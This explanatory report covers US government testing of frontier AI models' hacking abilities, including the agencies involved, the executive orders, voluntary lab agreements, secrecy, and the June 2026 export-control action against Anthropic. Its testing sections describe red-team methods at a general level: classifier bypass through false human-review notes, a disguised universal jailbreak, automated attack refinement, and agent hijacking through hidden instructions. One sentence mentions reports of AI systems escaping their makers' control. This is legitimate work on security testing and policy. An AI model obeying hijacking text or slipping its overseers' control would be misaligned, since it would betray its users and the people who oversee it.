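# Secrecy and accountability in government testing of AI models' hacking abilities

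## What do governments test, and which agencies do it?

Governments test the most capable AI models to find out how well they can break into computer systems. In the United States and the United Kingdom, officials often run these tests before a company puts a model on sale. They test because a model that can find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it helps the program's owner repair the flaw early, but also helps a criminal or a foreign state exploit it before it is fixed. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, therefore has agencies assess models for both defensive and offensive use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

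To judge how dangerous such a model is, testers have to know what skilled attackers can already do without it and which defences would stop them. Intelligence agencies that do their own hacking hold some of this knowledge and keep it secret, so assessing a private company's model partly depends on expertise that is restricted to people with security clearances.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to respond. Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, either alone or by helping a person.

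Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. They complicate testing because a model may refuse a task it is able to do, and a patient attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often give US testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI, NIST's office for testing AI models, evaluates models both before and after their release to customers. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

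### Kinds of cyber test

The simplest cyber test is an isolated puzzle, which hackers call a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester builds a small program or website with a known weakness and hides a piece of text behind it. A model that returns the text has solved the puzzle. A computer can score hundreds of these without human help, so puzzles are good for comparing models and for tracking progress over time. They are poor evidence about real attacks, because every puzzle has a solution and nobody is defending the system. Also, once the best models solve nearly all the puzzles, their scores are too similar to show which model is better.

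Puzzles that circulate online can end up in models' training data, and a high score then reflects memory as well as skill. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, head of policy at the evaluation company Scale AI, argued that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test needs questions that no model has seen. He was discussing a chemistry benchmark that Scale had built with the US government, but the argument applies equally to hacking puzzles, and it is a reason for secrecy that does not depend on national security.

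Other tests use real software. The tester may give a model the code of a widely used program and ask it to look for vulnerabilities, or give it a known vulnerability and ask for an exploit. In July 2026 CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's body for testing AI models, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit once it has the vulnerability. A high score is evidence that a model can write exploits, but it doesn't show whether the model would have found the vulnerability unaided.

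Searching for unknown flaws is closer to what attackers and defenders do, but it is much harder to score. Without a complete list of the flaws, testers can count what the model found but not what it missed, and someone has to confirm that each find is real. Each confirmed find is also a live zero-day, so the testers must decide whom to tell and how soon, and their report is sensitive even if nobody has formally classified it.

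The most ambitious tests place a model in a simulated computer network, often called a cyber range, and give it a goal that takes several steps, such as reaching a protected file on another machine. The model has to explore, get past one barrier, use what it gained to attempt the next, and recover from its mistakes. Success is good evidence that it can complete a long attack with little supervision, which no single puzzle can show. Ranges are expensive to build, though, so results tend to come from only a few of them. Many ranges also have nobody watching for intruders, so a model that takes one over might still fail against a bank with an alert security team.

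Failure is weaker evidence than success in all of these tests, because the model might have succeeded with better software tools, more attempts or more computing time. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. A test in which the model works alone also does not measure how much it would help a person, which evaluators call uplift. NIST is accepting public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift until February 22, 2027.

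### The US agencies and their jobs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian tester. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes its job. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity listed as the first example. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods. The statement does not give it the power to compel a company to hand over a model.

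By October 2026 the administration had renamed the office to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its job did not obviously change. NIST's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, now of "commercial SI systems". The office signed the May 2026 testing agreements and assessed Kimi K3 under its earlier name, CAISI.

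The US center is a small office for the work it does. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. As of November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director. It also lacks a firm basis in law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the office in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

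The National Security Agency (NSA) is mainly responsible for classified cyber testing. It intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems, so its staff know both how to hack systems and how to defend them. Its AI Security Center deals with threats to and from AI systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships, through that center, with "willing private-sector companies" to protect their technology. The help includes shared threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint red-team exercises, in which experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Trump also told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing national-security AI, "at appropriate classification levels".

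Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported for the news site Nextgov that the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

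The NSA is part of the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, which wants to buy frontier models itself. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The department now has a role in two kinds of testing. Tests before a purchase mostly check whether a model is reliable and follows its operators' instructions, while public-safety tests examine what a stranger could do with the model if it were released.

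The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies. It can issue binding instructions to those agencies, and it helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. CISA has the most direct use for a warning that models have become better at some form of attack, because its job is to prepare defences. Under the 2026 order, it also works with the NSA and the Treasury to develop the classified benchmark. The Treasury is an unusual participant, and its other task is to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found by scanning.

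The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates US cyber policy from the White House. Its formal role in testing is to be consulted on the benchmark and on which models cross the threshold, but its actual influence may be larger. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that Lutnick had six months earlier invited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to co-manage CAISI. Three senior CAISI officials would now report to the two men, according to the same account. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither amounts to a published change in who runs the center.

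### From the 2023 order to the present arrangement

President Biden took the first step towards this system in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their capacity for "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and included models sold with safeguards against such use. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers tell the government how they protected these models from theft. They also had to hand over the results of their own red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits. Until officials settled on a better criterion, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

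The order required companies to report their own tests. It did not require them to submit their models to government testers, or require anyone to publish the results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

In October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, divided the work between civilian and intelligence testers. Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor at NIST, the main point of contact for AI companies. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, and to test at least two frontier models within 180 days if the companies cooperated. It had to examine several dangers, including offensive cyber operations.

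The NSA's AI Security Center received a parallel assignment to develop, within 120 days, "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The institute and the NSA were therefore examining much the same danger, though only the institute used materials it could in principle show to outsiders.

Biden's memorandum also required any agency that tested AI systems for safety to share its results with the institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. The institute had to report to the President at least once a year on its findings, whether developers' fixes had worked, and whether the test methods were good enough. If any agency found a model that could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer. The memorandum contained no general duty to inform the public, and it had a classified annex.

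In June 2025 Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In a combative announcement, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". The testing of hacking ability changed less than the new name suggested. CAISI kept cyber testing, the voluntary agreements and the lead role in unclassified evaluations. Its list of tasks no longer included considering risks to civil rights, such as discrimination, which the 2024 memorandum had asked the institute to do where appropriate.

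NSM-25, issued in 2024, outlived the 2023 Executive Order 14110 by more than a year. Trump's January 2025 order only called for a review of Biden's national security memoranda, and NSM-25 remained in force until NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced it in June 2026. CAISI continues under its newer name, on the authority of the Commerce Secretary, alongside Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11.

The replacement memorandum, NSPM-11, assigns work to the NSA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, but it does not mention the Commerce Department or its testing center. It also omits the earlier 30-day rule for sharing results and the yearly report to the President. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director makes the determination, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, is one of several offices to be consulted. Officials may have restated the old arrangements in the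 new memorandum's classified annex or in the unpublished review framework of July 31, 2026, which governs how companies may submit covered frontier models before release, but outsiders cannot tell. The public documents suggest a larger role for the NSA and a smaller one for the civilian testing center.

### What can be secret

Secrecy can cover the rules of testing, the test materials, the results, and the decisions that officials base on those results. Any one of these can be public while the others are secret.

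The rules determine who may submit a model, on what terms, and how capable it must be to count as dangerous. They are currently only partly public. Anyone can read Executive Order 14409, but not the review framework or the threshold in the classified benchmark. Test materials include the puzzles, simulated networks and any unpublished vulnerabilities that testers use. Even a government committed to openness would have reason to keep some of these materials secret, because a test soon stops being useful once it is published.

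Test results range from a single score to a list of specific flaws in named software, and the reasons for publishing a score differ from the reasons for publishing such a list. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular AI systems had ceased. However, the center is still releasing guidance on how to test, including a draft guide on uplift that is open for public comment.

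Officials decide what to do with a test result. They may designate the model as a covered frontier model, help choose who gets it early, or do nothing. A decision can become public without the evidence for it. For example, if news gets out that the NSA's director has designated a model, but the score and the threshold remain classified, people outside the government can't judge whether the test supported the designation.

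## How do AI labs give government testers access to their models?

AI companies give US government testers access through voluntary agreements with CAISI. By May 2026, at least five companies had signed one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test their models before and after release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from the NSA and other agencies can take part. CAISI and the companies have described the arrangement in announcements, slides and blog posts, but do not appear to have published the text of any agreement.

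### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a document that sets out how two parties intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce a model's risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

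Until then, the government had mostly relied on what companies told it. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies, as FedScoop reported at the time, and the 2023 executive order made developers report the results of their own tests. The two memoranda went further by letting government staff examine the models directly.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST attributed the changes to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025, but did not say what the changes were. A spokesperson confirmed only that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's public description of the agreements shifted in emphasis from safety research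 in 2024 to national security testing in 2026, when it added that the testing would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It may have signed one of them, or one with another company, more than a month earlier. In March 27 slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) appears to count three memoranda with frontier developers, although it had announced only two by then.

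The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", meaning computer systems and rooms approved for classified information. Testers there can use the intelligence agencies' secret knowledge, but may then be unable to share everything they learn with the public or with company staff who lack security clearances.

CAISI reports more than 40 completed evaluations, but NIST gave no breakdown by company, by subject or by whether the model was already on sale. The figure shows that testing has become routine, but not how many of the evaluations concerned hacking or how thorough they were.

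Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's own agreement mainly as joint research. Microsoft and NIST are to develop better ways of probing AI systems for misuse and unexpected behaviour, with shared datasets and workflows that other testers could reproduce. Companies may therefore have agreed to rather different things under the same general heading.

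By May 11, the Commerce Department had already removed the announcement of the three new agreements, according to Rozen (2026) in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The department did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, Rozen's news agency. *The White House is at war with itself*, published by The Next Web, reports that CAISI staff were told to take the page down but not why. The news site linked the removal to a struggle among the Commerce Department, security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and aides who opposed regulation. That explanation is plausible, but no official has confirmed it. Removing the page did not by itself cancel the agreements, but it took away the government's main public description of them.

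### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government, and uses it to borrow specialists it needs but does not employ. NIST set up the taskforce in November 2024, a month after President Biden's national security memorandum.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members. The Defense Department joined through the NSA and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the Department of Homeland Security joined through CISA. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, which research nuclear weapons, energy and computing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) added medical and biological expertise. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were participating. NIST's March slides name only CAISI, Homeland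 Security, Energy, Defense, the NSA and the NIH, so it is not clear who the others are.

The members lend staff and technical facilities, develop new test methods together, and conduct joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. This could help substantially with hacking tests, because someone who has attacked or defended real networks is better placed than a civilian tester to judge whether a simulated network was realistic and which of the model's steps would worry a professional.

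CAISI also passes information to the agencies. According to the same slides, one of the taskforce's three goals is to distribute findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". CISA could use the findings for defence, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems. A company may agree to a test to improve its safeguards, and the findings may then reach an agency with other uses for them. NIST has not explained whether the "findings" include only scores and general conclusions or also working methods of attack.

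The taskforce has a civilian chair and predates the classified benchmark that the NSA and other agencies are developing under Executive Order 14409. The same NSA experts could contribute to both.

### The course of a test

No public document describes a single cooperative test from beginning to end. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on September 12, 2025. Together with NIST's descriptions, they cover most of the steps, but they focus on tests of safeguards and product security and include little about tests of the models' own hacking ability.

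A test begins when the company tells the government that it has a model to examine, which is the least documented step. The 2024 agreements cover "major new models", but neither NIST nor the companies have publicly defined "major" or stated how many days before release companies should provide a model. In practice, companies may not give notice at a single moment. Anthropic wrote that its work with the two governments began as consultations and grew into access "at various stages of model development". Testers in contact with a company all year will usually know about a new model long before its launch.

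The company then arranges access. A tester can get much further with inside information than with an ordinary customer account. Anthropic gave government testers early versions of its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for harmful content, and showed them the classifiers' scores for each attempted attack. It also gave them descriptions of how the safeguards fitted together, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules on which requests it prohibits.

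Both companies described access to running systems, and neither mentioned handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who had the weights could run the model independently. Tests in a classified environment may work differently, because the model has to run on approved systems and the company may need to install a copy there. NIST did not explain in its announcement how companies supply models for such tests.

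Next, the company removes some or all of the model's safeguards. Companies normally forbid customers to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into doing something its safeguards should prevent. According to the NIST slides, the memoranda waive the company's terms of service so that CAISI may "jailbreak and probe for security issues".

Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Some versions were "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. Testers could use these to measure what the model could do when it did not refuse, and to judge how harmful a successful jailbreak would be by comparing the jailbroken model's output with the helpful-only model's.

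During a test, CAISI's staff attack the system or set the model tasks. The best-documented example is the testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access, studied how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

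CAISI's team at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. The combination got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities. A specialist in only software security or only AI might well have missed the attack, because it depended on weaknesses of both kinds.

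The order of events in OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found these flaws after the product went on sale, even though it had seen an early version. Access before release therefore does not guarantee that testers will find a serious problem in time, so the provision for testing after release matters too. Because the case concerned a product's security against outside attackers, it does not show how well CAISI can measure a model's own ability to attack other systems.

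CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote that it kept daily communication channels open during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions. Speed matters because until the company fixes a flaw, anyone who knows about it could misuse it or let it leak.

Some weaknesses that government testers find take much more work to fix than others. Testers found they could bypass one of Anthropic's early classifiers by adding false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests. It disguised the conversation so that the classifiers did not recognise it. A patch against that one disguise would not have stopped similar ones, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

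The testers also automated part of this work with a program that improves attacks step by step, which they used to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its defences when it published its account. According to NIST's slides, CAISI has a similar system that generates attacks, keeps and varies the more successful ones, and measures how much effort it takes to hijack different models. NIST argued that fixed security tests often make a model look safer than it is because a real attacker adapts to the defences.

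These results come from unusually favourable conditions. OpenAI made this point about the British institute, whose staff could see the reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitoring models and worked without the system that normally bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have neither advantage. A jailbreak found this way proves that a weakness exists, but an outsider might need much longer to find it and might be banned first.

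Finally, the company may mention the test in its system card, its published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. The companies' accounts and NIST's announcements mention no duty to do so. OpenAI directed readers to the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for more about its work on biological safeguards, including tests by outside partners. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments names CAISI among the organisations that have evaluated its models. Such a mention shows that a test took place, but readers need the method and the result to learn much from the test.

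In September 2025, NIST confirmed in a short statement that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues, but it left most of the details, including the concrete improvements, to the companies' blog posts. NIST's confirmation makes the basic story credible. However, both companies chose which cases to describe, and they mostly chose problems they had already solved. Anthropic did not separate CAISI's discoveries from those of the British institute. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber capabilities for more than a year, but its post includes no results from those evaluations.

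### Unpublished terms

A memorandum of understanding usually states what the parties intend and is not a contract that a court would enforce. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two original memoranda as not legally binding. A memorandum can still contain binding clauses, often about confidentiality, so readers would need the text of the two memoranda to check whether they do.

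The most specific public account of the memoranda's terms is a single table in NIST's slides. The memoranda give CAISI privileged access to models before and after they go into use, and a waiver of the terms of service. Both sides also share evaluation results confidentially to improve safeguards and develop test methods.

CAISI uses other kinds of agreement with organisations that help it build tests. One is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between the government and a private partner. FedScoop reported that Scale AI's chemistry benchmark came out of such an agreement. CAISI's CRADA partners also include the evaluation group METR, the research organisation RAND and several universities. Through these agreements and related ones for data, CAISI gets private benchmarks and company data, and it can share benchmarks that it has improved. NIST's table lists this sharing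 as a benefit of the agreements on test materials, but for the developers' memoranda it lists only confidential sharing of results.

The public descriptions leave several practical questions open:

- **Confidentiality.** The slides do not specify who may see the confidential results. The TRAINS Taskforce exists partly to pass findings to other agencies, so "confidential" cannot mean that they stay within CAISI. It is unclear whether a company learns which agencies have received them, or can object.
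- **Use beyond testing.** A model without safeguards would be useful to an agency that looks for vulnerabilities in foreign software. The stated purpose of the waiver is to probe the model for security issues, which suggests a limit, but a line on a slide is weak evidence of what a company has permitted. There is no public evidence that any agency has used a model supplied for testing in this way.
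- **Retention.** Testers accumulate prompts, outputs, internal company documents and sometimes working exploits. CAISI has not published rules on how long it or its partner agencies keep them, or on what happens to a model copy after a classified test.
- **Publication.** Companies can evidently describe some of the work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Outsiders do not know whether they need CAISI's permission, or whether CAISI needs theirs before it publishes a result.

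In March 2026, CAISI began a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing private data, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods might let a tester keep its questions secret from the company while the company keeps its model secret from the tester, but they would not determine who may use the results afterwards.

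In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House's cyber and science directors about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). If CAISI stops publishing, the companies' own accounts will become the main public source of information on tests of their products.

### What "voluntary" means

Companies do not have to sign an agreement with CAISI, and as far as the public record shows, those that have signed can stop cooperating. CAISI can also decline to test a model. If Anthropic withheld its next model, CAISI could complain or appeal to the White House, but nothing published about the agreements suggests that it could demand the model or delay the release. NIST describes the fixes that result from testing as "voluntary product improvements". A company may therefore release a model whatever the testers found, and a completed test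 does not mean that the government has approved the model.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety in a November 2026 report carried by ABC News. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. They can examine a car already on sale without its maker's cooperation. CAISI can do the same with a released model, up to a point, but it must rely on the developer for an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

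This dependence has some benefits. A company that expects help may show testers more than one that fears punishment would, and the internal documents and live classifier scores that Anthropic shared go well beyond a minimal inspection. The parties can also change the arrangement quickly, since NIST wrote that the agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. But testers have reason to avoid upsetting the companies they rely on, and a company can be especially selective about access to the models that worry it most.

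A lab's relationship with government testers depends heavily on the people who maintain it, and CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

Companies may still feel they have little choice, since the government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI gave corporate technology buyers "political insurance", because choosing a supplier out of favour with the government would be risky. He also said this insurance has limits. The Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company was taking part in CAISI's evaluations.

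Some companies want the government to do more testing. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead evaluations of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI has an interest in this outcome, since it also wants a single national system of safety rules. Still, its position suggests that developers see CAISI's tests as more than a burden.

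In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump extended the voluntary approach with a safety pact calling for "tremendous self-policing" by leading companies. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

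## Can a secret US review hold back a model's release?

In practice the US government can hold back a model, and it did so twice in June 2026. A Commerce Department export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Neither action depended on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed at the start of the month and which gives officials no power to stop a release. But both gave companies reason to wonder what would happen if they declined a voluntary review.

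### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, according to an overview by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the shorter period was a minor win for the industry but called the two versions "practically the same document". He wrote that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

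Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to build the system.

Under clause (a), the agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, which measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department, none of whom has a veto. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is consulted on the system as a whole but is not listed among those consulted on this decision. The clause concerns capabilities and does not mention safeguards, so a model could be covered however well its developer has protected it. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is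 not entitled to see its own result.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary review framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model early. The framework is meant to include requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk and how agencies use the model. Rules on use would fill a gap in the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements, but any such rules are in a document the public has not seen.

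The 30 days cover the period before a model's release to trusted partners. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the delay to general sale can therefore be longer. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. It also contains no pass mark, approval step or instructions for what officials should do if the tests alarm them. On paper, a company could submit a model, wait 30 days and release it even after being told it was dangerous.

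Trump added in clause (c) that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This prevents officials from relying on section 3 to create a licence but not from using other laws, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### What is known of the review framework

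In early August, a White House official said that the framework had been completed by its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but would not describe its contents, saying that its being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a freedom of information lawsuit for the framework's text, includes the remark, first reported by Axios.

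On August 4, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the document, according to unnamed sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini described what they saw as a current draft and could not establish whether it was final, which doesn't quite match the official's account of a finished framework. The White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

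The companies under review have therefore seen at least a version of the rules, while their customers, smaller competitors and outside researchers have not. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from the executive order that commissioned it. Under that order, participation is voluntary, access to a model lasts up to 30 days, and the review concerns hacking ability. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

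Later in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported. This goes further than the order's language on covered frontier models suggests. The NSA has a practical reason to want this access, since it cannot tell whether a model passes the threshold without testing it, and some models it tests will fall short. But an agency that sees every model before release would know far more about the industry than one that examines a few dangerous ones.

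### The export-control order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, in June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, and the government testing did not hold back Fable's release.

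Security researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

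Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing lists of goods and destinations, but it uses these letters to tell one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.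 The public first learned of this letter from Anthropic, and could read it four days later because Bloomberg had obtained a copy.

The two sides disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon and presented the export order as a last resort. An official quoted by Axios likewise said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

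Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

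Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because neither the government nor Amazon has published the demonstration. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, said it was unclear whether any third party had checked the claim. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

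Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Defense Department had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts are consistent with a political motive but do not prove one. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later also makes it less likely that the government was acting only against Anthropic.

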